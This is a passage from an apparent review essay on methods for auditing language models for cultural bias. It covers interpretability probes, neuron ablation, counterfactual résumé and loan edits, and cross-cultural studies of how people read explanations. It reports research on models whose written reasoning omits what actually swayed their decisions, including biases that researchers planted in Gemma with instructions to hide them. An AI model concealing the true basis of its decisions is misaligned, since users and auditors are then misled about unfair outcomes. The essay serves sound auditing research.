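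A neuron could also score high because it helps with multiple-choice questions in general. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the score each neuron received when the prompt contained only the answer options. They also discarded neurons that mattered in a simple reading exercise whose answer was always a country mentioned in the passage, because these neurons may track only country names. Fewer than 1% of all neurons remained.

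They chose the neurons using questions about food, work and sport, then tested the models on questions about education, family and holidays. Random guessing would score 25% on these cultural questions. The last column shows accuracy on a separate test of general common sense, before and after switching off the chosen neurons:

| Model | All neurons on | Chosen neurons off | Random neurons off | Common sense, before and after |
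|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 66.0% | 35.8% | 65.5% | 81.8%, 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2% | 37.9% | 63.6% | 79.7%, 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2% | 32.2% | 57.8% | 76.7%, 52.0% |

The comparison with random neurons makes this convincing evidence that the models use the chosen neurons to answer cultural questions. The neurons aren't equally specialized in every model, though. Llama lost almost as much accuracy on common-sense questions as on cultural ones. Some of the common-sense questions depend on cultural knowledge, but that seems unlikely to explain a drop of 25 points.

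The neurons also seem to matter more for facts than for values. When the models predicted answers to the World Values Survey, switching off the neurons caused a statistically significant drop in scores for only three of six models, and two models scored slightly higher.

These findings don't show that a model is biased, because switching off the neurons makes it worse at answering questions about many countries without showing which country it favors. The method is more useful for studying how a bias might arise. Yamamoto and colleagues trained Gemma on two ordinary language exercises, changing only about 10% of the model at a time. Its scores on cultural tests fell when they changed the parts with the most culture neurons, but hardly moved when they changed parts with none. A developer could therefore damage a model's cultural knowledge while training it for something unrelated, and would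 have no particular reason to check.

An earlier study located culture neurons mainly in the upper layers, while Yamamoto and colleagues, using a different method, found them in the early and middle layers. When they repeated the earlier study's method on Gemma, they could not reproduce its result, and switching off the neurons it selected barely affected the scores.

### Features that predict but do not control

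A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers prefer the features that sparse autoencoders extract, which some of the AuditBench tools also used. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) uses these features to identify a model's default culture and then steer its answers toward another. If this worked reliably, an auditor could confirm a suspected American default by turning down the relevant feature and checking whether the answers changed.

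*The Culture Within* (2026) examines whether a few features determine how models respond to norms that contradict the country in the prompt, and in particular whether they resist those norms. A few features accounted for most of the decision only in Qwen. In Llama and Gemma, the best single feature predicted the response with scores of 0.62 and 0.66, and all the features together scored 0.72 and 0.79, below the 0.78 and 0.83 from the full activations. Changing features in Qwen affected its answers much less than the features' predictive power would suggest. A feature that predicts a cultural bias may therefore not cause it.

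The autoencoders also lose information. At almost every layer, the error they introduced was larger than the differences between the cases that *The Culture Within* tried to tell apart. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a list of features could therefore miss a bias that the autoencoder left out.

### A bias that moves when the model changes

Some studies look at the connections between a model's components instead of neurons or features. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, gave GPT-2 and Llama 2 unfinished sentences such as "Afghan people are so" and measured how positive or negative the likely next words were. To find the connections responsible, they replaced the nationality with a meaningless word and estimated how much the change in each connection's signal affected the result. A small share of connections seemed to account for most of the bias, but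 the set changed when the sentence began with "As expected", although the meaning was nearly the same.

In October 2026, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues published *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, a similar study of "us versus them" bias, the tendency to continue sentences about "we" more positively than sentences about "they". They used 660 prompts covering identities such as religions, professions and political views, and tested two versions of GPT-2 as well as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They too report that the bias is concentrated in a small number of connections.

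Their measurements support a weaker version of this claim. When they cut a model down to its 30 highest-ranked connections, its bias score differed from the full model's by 61% to 86%. Disrupting the top 1% of connections lowered the bias score by 3% to 36%, depending on the model, while disrupting the same number of random connections lowered it by 2% to 10%. The highest-ranked connections matter more than random ones, but much of the bias seems to lie elsewhere.

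The connections also change with further training. Prama and colleagues trained the models on Shakespeare's works, which are unrelated to the prompts, and then listed the 300 most important connections again. For positive continuations about "we", only 2% of Llama 2's original connections were still on the list. After training designed to reduce the bias, none of Llama 3's original connections remained. GPT-2 Small, by far the smallest model, kept at least 88% of its original connections in every comparison. An auditor who mapped a bias in one version of a model might therefore have to start again after each update.

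Disrupting the connections also damaged the models' general language ability, as Chandna and colleagues had found for nationality and gender bias. Part of the fall in the bias score may have occurred only because the models had become worse at predicting words.

### What the examiner has to supply

These methods differ in how much an examiner must already suspect:

| Method | What the examiner supplies | Could it reveal a culture that nobody listed? |
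|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | An open question about the activations | Yes, but the answer may be the decoder's own habit |
| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing to extract the features, but usually labeled examples to choose among them | Yes, if someone recognizes the feature |
| Linear probe | Examples labeled by culture | No |
| Neuron scores | Cultural questions with correct answers, sorted by country to find neurons for one culture | No |
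| Connection scores | Matched prompts and a way to measure the bias | No |

The methods that allow open questions provide the weakest evidence of cause. The decoder produced Japan without any prompting, but nobody has shown that Japan affected an answer. The neuron study has the most convincing test of cause, but it needed thousands of questions that named a country and came with an answer key. Researchers have also edited the directions for race and gender in the activations of hiring models, but they had to choose those attributes first.

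An auditor could use a decoder to get ideas and simpler tests to check them. If the decoder's output mentions Japan, for instance, the auditor could ask the model a few hundred everyday questions that name no country and count how many answers are Japanese. AuditBench suggests that finding the right hypothesis is harder than checking it, so even a decoder that often gives false leads could be worth running.

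### A culture as a single direction

Probes, features and steering all treat a culture as having a fixed place in the activations. In a survey of this research, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, Naseem (2026) warns that such work can reduce varied cultures to "simplified feature vectors". Cultures change and people within them disagree, so a fixed representation may reinforce stereotypes. Naseem adds that most researchers in the field come from Western settings and may miss important biases. He also notes that choosing which cultural perspectives to prioritize is partly a matter of power.

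The "Egyptian" category in the mythology study is narrow. It consists of ancient gods and spirits such as Thoth and Bes, and the study's non-English questions about them are in Modern Standard Arabic. Most Egyptians today are Muslims or Christians. A probe that recognizes this category has learned something about ancient religion, so an auditor could not use it to check whether a chatbot understands people in Cairo.

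In the neuron study, national cultures did not appear to be fully separate. Switching off the neurons chosen for Mexico hurt answers about Mexico most, and answers about Spain were typically among the next most affected. But the method started from country labels and discarded neurons that did not stand out for a particular country, so it could not have found a division within Mexico, such as between Indigenous and other communities.

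The objection is most serious when someone uses these representations to change a model's behavior. Suppose a developer finds a "Nigerian" direction and strengthens it whenever a user is in Nigeria. The young woman in Lagos who asks about marrying against her parents' wishes might then get the advice that the model associates with an average Nigerian, whatever her religion, ethnic group or opinion. This worry is realistic because the most accurate model in Ziaei's study already gave nearly identical answers for very different Nigerians.

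A crude label can be good enough for finding a bias. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot gives American unemployment rules to a user in Germany only needs to tell the two countries apart, so differences among Americans don't matter. A single national label is much less useful for judging advice about marriage, because the model is likely to misrepresent the variety within a country.

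## Changing the input and comparing the effect with the model's stated reasons

Users of a closed model can change its input and see whether the output changes, even though they can't read its activations. Kruspe suggested making many such changes to look for bias. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the process by using one language model to choose what to change, then checked whether the tested model's stated reasons mentioned the change.

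### Why written reasoning can omit a cause

A language model writes its chain of thought as it writes anything else, by predicting likely text. Explanations of loan decisions usually discuss income and debt, so a model will probably mention these even if something else changed the decision. The process doesn't require it to list every part of the application that affected the outcome.

In an early experiment summarized in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues made changes that should not affect a model's answer, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question or suggesting a wrong answer. The models' answers changed, but their written reasoning did not show why. To test whether models needed this reasoning, Lanham and colleagues asked for answers without it, inserted mistakes into it, or replaced it with meaningless tokens, then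 checked whether the answers changed. The results varied by model and task.

Whether a model acknowledges an influence can also depend on the kind of influence. In a logic-puzzle test described in *Lie to Me* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If cultural cues work the same way, a model's stated reasons may include a cue that looks like a problem and omit one that looks ordinary.

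*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is plausible, since any short explanation leaves things out. But an auditor who relies on the explanation will still miss the omitted factor.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) suggests that written reasoning may be more accurate on problems that a model can't solve without it. Screening résumés is different, because a model can easily find respectable reasons for either decision.

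### From 30 applications to a list of biases

The method of Arcuschin and colleagues starts with a collection of applications and needs no list of suspected biases:

1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each group.
2. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 applications and proposes attributes that might sway a biased person. It doesn't see any decisions by the model under test. For each attribute, it writes one instruction for adding it to an application and another for removing it.
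3. A second model follows the instructions and writes two versions of each application.
4. A third model rates a sample of the pairs. If more than a quarter of them differ in some other way that could affect the decision, the program discards the attribute.
5. The model under test decides on the original applications and explains its decisions. The program discards any attribute that more than 30% of the explanations cite as a reason.
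6. The model under test decides on the paired versions, starting with 200 pairs. The program discards an attribute if the explanations cite it in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.
7. A statistical test checks whether the flips favor one version. If they do, the attribute is an unverbalized bias.

The check for other differences removed 42% of the attributes. For example, one instruction was meant to make résumés longer or shorter, but the short versions also lost most of the candidate's achievements. A model that chose the long version could then have been sensibly choosing the stronger candidate.

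### Counting the decisions that flip

Suppose the attribute is fluent Spanish, and the program creates 1,000 pairs of résumés, each with one version that includes it and one that doesn't. The model makes the same decision on both versions in 913 pairs. In 62 pairs it accepts only the version with Spanish, and in 25 it accepts only the version without. The effect is (62 − 25) ÷ 1,000, or 3.7 percentage points.

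McNemar's test ignores the 913 pairs and asks whether a split as uneven as 62 to 25 could easily happen by chance, as if someone had tossed a coin 87 times:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(62-25)^2}{62+25} \approx 15.7$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of flips in each direction. If Spanish made no difference, a result this uneven would have a probability of about 0.00007. (A more cautious version of the formula subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives about 0.0001.)

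Researchers usually accept a result if this probability is below 0.05, but at that cutoff, about four of 80 attributes with no effect would pass by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide 0.05 by the number of attributes tested. With 80 attributes the cutoff is 0.000625, and the Spanish result still passes.

The program also reads the explanations for the 87 flipped pairs. If about 10% of them cite Spanish as a reason, the program counts Spanish as an unverbalized bias. If half of them do, it removes Spanish from the list, although the effect on applicants is the same.

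### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. They found 52 unverbalized biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and an average of 3.4. Most concerned gender or race, and all of those favored women or minority groups. These are the results closest to culture:

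| What the model favored | Task | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B 4.0 |
| Proficient English | Loans | Gemma 3 27B 4.8, Gemma 3 12B 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.1 |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 27B 4.4, Gemma 3 12B 3.3 |
| Minority religion | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 3.7 |
| Minority ethnicity | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 6.0 |

Only 35 of the 52 results (67%) have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, which seems to contradict the strict test they all passed. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method designed for two separate groups of people, which ignores that each application is compared with its own twin. For minority religion, the interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.000001. The 67% figure therefore probably understates the strength of the evidence.

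The sizes of the effects are less certain. Arcuschin and colleagues call them lower bounds because their strict test misses borderline cases. But a strict test also tends to select effects that chance has inflated, so some published effects are probably overestimates. In a side experiment with Gemma 3 12B, Spanish raised acceptance by 5.0 points on the first 200 pairs. When the researchers retested Spanish on the same model with all 1,336 résumés and three new sets of edits, the effects were 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points.

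The side experiment tested whether Spanish in particular, or any second language, raises acceptance. Across four models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had almost no effect and Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models respond partly to an association with Hispanic applicants. However, Spanish is more useful than French or German in most American workplaces, and none of the four languages passed the full test.

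Repeated searches gave similar but not identical lists. In five runs on loan applications, Gemma 3 12B favored women every time, proficient English and formal tone four times, and minority ethnicity twice.

The researchers also planted biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favor certain applicants and hide it. The program detected 34 of 40 such biases and wrongly classified the other six as disclosed. This detection rate is higher than most tools achieved in AuditBench, but the task was easier because the researchers chose the planted biases from attributes the program had already proposed. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the program would generate the right attribute.

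### Biases that the models did disclose

The same study also has evidence in favor of written reasoning. For six of the seven models, 83% of the attributes that did not make the final list dropped out because the model's explanations cited them, and the other 17% because they had no significant effect.

The 83% does not mean that models disclose most of their biases. Many of the attributes were ordinary considerations, such as seniority in a job application, and the program discarded more than half of the attributes in the 83% before testing whether they had any effect. Religion also counts as disclosed if a model cites it in only 31% of flipped decisions. Even an explanation that dismisses religion as irrelevant counts as citing it, whether or not religion affects the decision.

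Models' explanations differ greatly in what they reveal. In university admissions, race came up in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary explanations, compared with 6.0% of GPT-4.1's. Grok inferred applicants' backgrounds from their surnames and counted diversity in their favor, although the instructions never mentioned diversity. An auditor who read Grok's explanations would soon notice this, but would rarely find any sign in GPT-4.1's that it also preferred minority applicants.

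In the one direct comparison, a reasoning model's explanations revealed no more of what influenced its answers than an ordinary model's did. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, with an ordinary model built from the same base. The program removed effects that the explanations cited, which were 97.0% of the significant effects for QwQ and 97.2% for the ordinary model. Each model had three unverbalized biases left.

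Some of the largest effects came from factors that the models' explanations cited. Proficient English raised acceptance by 21.5 points in one hiring test, and the explanations cited it 79% of the time. Living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points and was always cited. Leaving these effects out makes sense in a study of hidden reasons, but not in a search for unanticipated bias. An examiner who had never considered how a hiring model treats people who learned English late in life would want the English effect listed first.

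### Realistic job details and edited activations

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance and studied how the hiring situation affects bias. They told models not to discriminate and gave them résumés from information technology workers, changing only the names and pronouns. In a simple setting, four open models showed racial gaps of about 2 points or less. When the researchers added the company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. Gaps were as large as 12 points in the main results, which average over four versions of the instructions, and up to 15 points for some individual combinations of model, setting and instructions.

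The effect of reasoning was hard to predict. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for a brief explanation removed the gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. An auditor who tested only the prompt asking for a brief explanation could easily have declared the models fair.

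The explanations never mentioned race or gender. The researchers looked especially closely at Claude Sonnet 4, using 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns. In one pair, both explanations noted that the candidate had worked mainly for the government and military, and each seems reasonable when read alone. The model accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that skills from that work would transfer, and rejected "Todd Baker" partly on the grounds that he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

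Karvonen and Marks then reduced the bias by editing the models' activations. For each layer, they found the direction $u$ that separates prompts about Black people from prompts about white people, and another for gender. They then changed the activations $v$ as follows:

$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here $v \cdot u$ is the position of the activations along that direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If prompts about white people average 3 and prompts about Black people average 1, the edit sets the position to 2 for every résumé. The rest of the model then has much less information about the candidate's race.

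The edits always reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. They also worked when the only clue to race was a college, such as Morehouse, whose students are mostly Black. The researchers had found the race direction without using colleges, so an auditor who names the right attribute doesn't have to list every cue that reveals it.

The edits had side effects in some models. Gemma 3 12B's score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points, and its acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, more than removing gaps of this size would explain. Edits for race and gender would probably not remove a penalty for Indian English, and finding a direction for that penalty would require examples from someone who already suspected it.

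The researchers also checked whether they could use internal features to predict bias in models that looked fair in simple tests. Models with more race- and gender-related features seemed to become more biased in realistic settings, but the researchers tested too few models to be sure. Their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

### Whether any other edit would have done the same

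A decision can flip because the model is sensitive to small changes of any kind. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Without this comparison, the 14.9% rate could be mistaken for evidence of gender bias.

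They recommend comparing every edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same number of words. When they reanalyzed an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests found an effect larger than the paraphrase's, and none of the five involved gender. Their approach can still detect real bias. In a test with short biographies, changing the person from a man to a woman consistently made two Qwen models less likely to answer "professor" rather than "nurse", even though the answer itself rarely changed.

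McNemar's test addresses part of this problem by checking whether more decisions flip in one direction than the other. In the Spanish example, a paraphrase might also flip 87 decisions, but about half should flip in each direction if the model is merely unstable. The test can't rule out that adding almost any favorable sentence to a résumé would push decisions in the same direction.

Results from Arcuschin and colleagues allow a rough check. In the runs where Spanish raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate by an average of 1.6 points, familiarity with Microsoft Office raised it by 1.8 and willingness to relocate by 2.8. This suggests that Gemma treated Spanish like any other small advantage. That explanation fits names and pronouns less well, because swapping them adds nothing to a candidate's qualifications.

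Editing the text to change how formal it sounds has a similar problem. In one printed example, the casual applicant wants a vacation to "have some great times", while the formal one wants a "much-needed" vacation with family. The edit changed the reason for the loan as well as the tone, and the model's explanation for rejecting the casual applicant was about the vacation.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

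The most extensive later test of hiring bias is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), in which Gao, Jiang and Yan gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted candidates with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. Of the 13 models from 2024 to 2026, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap.

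This confirms the direction of the bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found and suggests that the bias has become small in some newer models. But Gao and colleagues gave the models little information about the employer, and Karvonen and Marks's findings suggest that a model that shows no gap in such a test may show one in realistic conditions. The models also gave one-word answers, so the study can't show whether newer models disclose their biases more often.

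Longer reasoning has mixed effects on fairness. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models with reasoning on and off. The models predicted income, reoffending or missed credit card payments for 41,404 pairs of people who differed only in sex or race. Turning reasoning on made predictions match in 620 pairs where they had differed, but made them differ in 3,508 pairs where they had matched, so the share of pairs with different predictions rose from 1.7% to 8.6%. The gap between groups grew in four of the nine combinations of model and task, shrank in four and barely changed in one.

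Both results are possible because flips in opposite directions cancel out in a group average. If reasoning causes 100 women and 100 men to lose a loan that an otherwise identical person of the other sex would get, the gap between the groups stays the same. An auditor who uses only McNemar's test would miss all 200 cases. However, many of the new differences may have little to do with sex or race. A long chain of thought gives any small change to the input more chances to alter the result, and Pan and colleagues report no comparison with harmless paraphrases.

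### What an edit can carry

None of these later studies had a program propose the attributes, so the approach of Arcuschin and colleagues remains the closest to a search for unanticipated bias. It still depends on which attributes o3 proposes. o3 is asked what might influence a "malicious or biased human", which favors prejudices that people have already written about. It may never propose the assumption that a question comes from an American, because that assumption involves no malice.

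Another limit is that the 30 sample applications can miss rare phrases. If a phrase such as "did the needful" appears in 1% of résumés, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of not containing it. The program also chooses applications that are typical of their group, which probably makes unusual phrases even rarer in the sample. If the sample contains no such phrases, o3 would have to propose Indian English without an example to prompt it.

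The edits work best for attributes that fit into a name or a sentence, and a worldview doesn't fit into either. No single sentence would change how the woman in Lagos who asks about marriage weighs her parents' wishes, and her question doesn't call for a yes-or-no decision that an edit could flip. Arcuschin and colleagues note that testers could measure another feature of open-ended answers, such as how often they mention a topic. But to measure how individualist the advice is, a tester must already suspect that individualism is the problem.

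The check for unrelated differences tightens this limit. It removed 65% of the hiring attributes, usually because the edits changed several things at once. But cultural differences often occur together. A résumé from Pune might differ in layout, qualifications and English, and a model could penalize the combination but none of the three alone. An edit that changed all three would probably fail the check.

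Edits can also create profiles that match few real people. In the loan experiments, the model may have reacted to the unusual combination of the name Miguel Garcia and Hinduism, as well as to the religion itself. "Minority religion" is also an American category, since most people in India are Hindu, and it may hide differences between religions. In a separate test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, applicants who said they were Muslim had a 4.2-point advantage over those who said they were Buddhist, but applicants with Buddhist names had a 3.2-point advantage over those with Muslim names.

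People with local knowledge can write richer edits. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues created 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and removed all names. They then added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. A Malay candidate might speak Malay, play in a kompang drum ensemble and volunteer at a mosque. Gemini 3 Flash could identify the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, even from languages alone.

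In the Singapore tests, résumés that suggested Chinese and Caucasian men did best across 18 models. In the American tests, models instead favored women and minorities, so an auditor can't assume that a model's bias has the same direction everywhere. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that even within one country the direction may depend on the wording of the job description. Asking for an explanation did not reliably make the decisions in Singapore fairer, and it increased the gaps for some models.

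The Singapore study shows that models can respond to cultural details that remain after an employer removes names, but the researchers chose those details because they already knew what the details suggested locally. They also used deliberate stereotypes, so the effect on real applicants could be smaller. Arcuschin and colleagues' program accepts suggestions from people, so an auditor could ask residents of Singapore or Pune which details matter there and test those details alongside the attributes that o3 proposes.

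## The people who read the explanations

When an explanation highlights "did the needful" in a job interview, a person still has to decide whether the phrase should have affected the score. A reviewer in Pune will probably recognize ordinary Indian English, while a reviewer in London may see a mistake and accept the score. Whether a tool exposes a cultural bias depends partly on who reads its output, and most research on these readers comes from a few rich countries.

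### Who took part in the user studies

In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) reviewed 206 studies, published from January 2012 to July 2022, that asked people about explanations of AI decisions. They recorded where the participants came from and whether each study's conclusions went beyond the people it had tested. They sorted countries using the psychology term WEIRD, which stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. About 12% of the world's people fit that description.

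| Finding | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No sign that the researchers had considered cultural differences | 193 of 206 | 93.7% |
| No information on participants' country or region | 99 of 206 | 48.1% |
| Participants only from WEIRD countries | 87 of 107 | 81.3% |
| Participants only from other countries | 9 of 107 | 8.4% |
| Participants from both | 11 of 107 | 10.3% |
| At least one conclusion that went beyond the people studied | 75 of 107 | 70.1% |

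The last four rows cover only the 107 studies that gave a country or region. The United States appeared in 53 of them, Britain in 13, China in five and India in four. One study mentioned Africa, without naming a country.

Peters and Carman write that most studies sampled only Western populations. This is true of 87 of the 107 studies that gave a country, but those 87 are only 42% of all 206 studies. The studies that gave no country could have been more diverse, though this seems unlikely. At least 60 of the 206 recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where about 80% of workers are American.

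A paper counted as drawing a broad conclusion if it contained even one sentence such as "users prefer X", however careful its other sentences were. By this strict rule, 63 of the 87 studies with only Western participants drew broad conclusions, as did 12 of the other 20. Overgeneralizing therefore seems to be common across the field, and it does more to hide Western readers' peculiarities only because researchers study Western readers much more often.

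Peters and Carman also read 34 literature reviews of such studies and found that 28 never mentioned that culture might affect what people need from an explanation. Two showed some concern about where participants came from, but neither measured how Western the samples were. One review warned against overgeneralizing but, in Peters and Carman's judgment, also overgeneralized.

All this shows who took part in the research, but it doesn't show that explanations work worse for anyone else. Peters and Carman say the data to settle that question did not exist. Their search covered only papers in English and ended a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so it includes almost nothing about the written reasoning that chatbot users now see. They suggest that research from China may since have reduced the imbalance.

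### Inner states and circumstances

Psychological research gives a reason to expect a difference. Someone explaining why a man robbed a bank can mention what he wanted and believed, or his poverty. In the studies that Peters and Carman cite, Americans tended to explain behavior by a person's attitudes, character or beliefs, while participants in India, South Korea, China and Saudi Arabia more often pointed to social norms, the difficulty of a task or economic circumstances.

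Explanations of AI decisions mostly describe what happens inside the model, and some use words such as "thinks" and "knows". Of the 206 studies, 183 tested this type of explanation, and only seven considered social rules, context or social functions. None compared how people respond to the two types. Peters and Carman suspect that many readers in collectivist cultures, where people tend to see themselves as closely tied to others, would find the usual explanations unsatisfying.

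Studies from several countries support the psychological finding, but most of them date from the 1980s and 1990s, and they concern how people explain other people. Peters and Carman present a selection of research and do not count the results for and against. They also warn that people within a country differ widely and that dividing the world into individualists and collectivists can lead to stereotyping.

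The inference from how people explain human behavior to how they read explanations of AI systems is weaker still. The researchers' "internal" category includes bar charts of feature importance, but a bar labeled "gender" describes the applicant, not a mental state of the model. We can infer little about how someone will read such a chart from their preference for explaining a bank robbery by poverty.

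Later work on robots gives another reason for caution. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) asked 468 people in a British sample to rate explanations of a household robot's actions. Some explanations gave the robot's goal, and others gave its belief about the situation, such as that it prepared a meal because "it was close to a usual mealtime". Earlier research had found that people who pay more attention to context preferred goals, although they might be expected to prefer beliefs about the situation. The new study found that explanations with both a goal and a belief were the most useful overall.

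The wording of an explanation may matter less for finding bias than the information in it. Peters and Carman rewrite several explanations to suit readers who care about circumstances. In one, they change the description of a program from "knowing" what a shape is to having the "task" of classifying it. The factors are the same in both versions, so a reader looking for an improper one would learn the same thing from either.

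Another of their rewrites adds useful information about other users. The original message, from a program called Wiski, reads that it "thinks" an exercise matches the user's level. The new version reads that the exercise suited most other users at that level, so a reader might ask who those users were. Similarly, if a reviewer in any country read in the interview model's explanation that high-scoring applicants in its training data rarely used "did the needful", they might ask where those applicants came from.

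### Comparing readers in different countries

Some newer studies compare readers across countries, though few of them vary the explanation. Said, Kang and Potinteu, in *The Influence of Content and Explainability*, come closest to doing so. They showed answers from a GPT-4-based chatbot to 297 people in Germany and South Korea, and varied how much context the chatbot gave. This is a good test because older research had found that Koreans wanted more context than Americans when explaining behavior.

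The Korean participants trusted the chatbot more and had a better experience with it. Taken together, participants from both countries trusted it less on disputed subjects such as migration than on health or entertainment. The effect of the explanations depended on the country and the subject, which supports the general claim that readers differ. But the conference abstract leaves out which explanations worked better in which country, so it can't confirm the prediction about context.

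Words such as "thinks" may also affect trust differently across cultures. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) tested this idea more broadly, by changing a chatbot's general manner rather than its explanations. The research began with a survey of 1,100 people in ten countries who had chatted with GPT-4o. Making the chatbot more humanlike reliably led people to see it as more human, but could raise trust in one population and lower it in another.

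Cultural fit can have a small effect on what people accept. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese and American participants edited drafts written in an indirect or a direct style. On a scale where higher scores mean that a person kept more of the draft, Japanese participants scored 0.904 for the indirect style, which is more typical of Japan, and 0.869 for the direct one. Americans scored about 0.94 for both. Both groups kept most of the text in either style, which suggests that an unfamiliar style does little to stop people from accepting what a model writes.

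None of these comparisons measured whether people in different countries notice different biases. The Worldwide Universities Network (WUN, 2026) has announced a larger experiment that will give a version of ChatGPT with added explanations to participants in Asia, Europe, Oceania and North America, but not Africa or South America.

### How people read confident wording in four languages

People also have to interpret uncertainty estimates. The simplest way for a chatbot to express doubt is to write "I think" instead of "It's definitely". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* provides the best evidence on how speakers of different languages interpret such phrases.

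The researchers first had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages, and told them to include a phrase that expressed certainty or doubt. Speakers of each language rated the strength of GPT-4o's phrases, and classifiers trained on those ratings labeled the Llama answers. GPT-4o mostly followed the habits of each language's speakers. In Japanese, whose speakers hedge often, 59% of its phrases were weak. The share of strong phrases was 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

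Next, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages (French, German and Japanese) and gave them difficult geography questions, half in English. Participants saw only the opening words of the AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. The researchers left Mandarin out of this part because the models had produced too few weak phrases.

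These are the results for GPT-4o. The last column multiplies the two before it, which estimates how often someone would rely on a wrong answer when the model used strong wording:

| Language | Wrong answers overall | Wrong when strongly worded | People relied on strong wording | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.0% | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 23.7% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
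| German | 22.2% | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 22.9% | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong less often than its answers overall, so its strong wording was somewhat informative. Strong wording was uninformative for the smallest Llama model in German, because 77% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, the same as for all its answers.

Japanese-English bilinguals relied more on the AI when using Japanese than when using English, at every strength of wording. The researchers infer that people discount hedges in a language where hedging is normal. That could explain why the bilinguals relied more on weak phrases in Japanese, but not why they also relied more on strong ones. German speakers relied less on strong wording in German than in English, and French speakers treated the phrases about the same in both languages.

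The estimated risk is highest for Japanese, but it doesn't account for how often the model uses strong wording. Strong phrases made up at most 41% of the Japanese total, so a Japanese speaker would rely on a wrong, strongly worded answer in at most 4.8% of all cases (0.41 × 11.7%). The same calculation gives 5.1% for German and 3.1% for English. Japanese speakers would also rely on some wrong answers with weak wording, which neither calculation includes. Both calculations are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions.

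The models are from 2024, and the questions were not about culture. Still, the results expose a problem with relying on hedging to warn users about cultural mistakes. If a developer trained a model to write "I think" whenever it was unsure about a funeral custom, an English speaker might look the answer up, while a Japanese speaker could take the phrase as ordinary politeness. Most users see only the words, but an auditor can avoid this difficulty by measuring the model's probabilities directly.

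Most chatbot answers contain no phrase indicating how confident the model is. Earlier research cited in the study found that language models rarely express their confidence unless asked, and that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones.

### Whether explanations help people notice unfairness

People who read an explanation correctly may still fail to see that a decision is unfair. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, participants noticed a bias when a bar in the chart was labeled "gender" but not when the bias worked through the name of a university. The type of explanation also matters. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user experiments, describes a study in which explanations of single decisions improved people's fairness judgments more than explanations of the whole model did. An explanation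 of one decision can show that an unfair feature affected a particular person.

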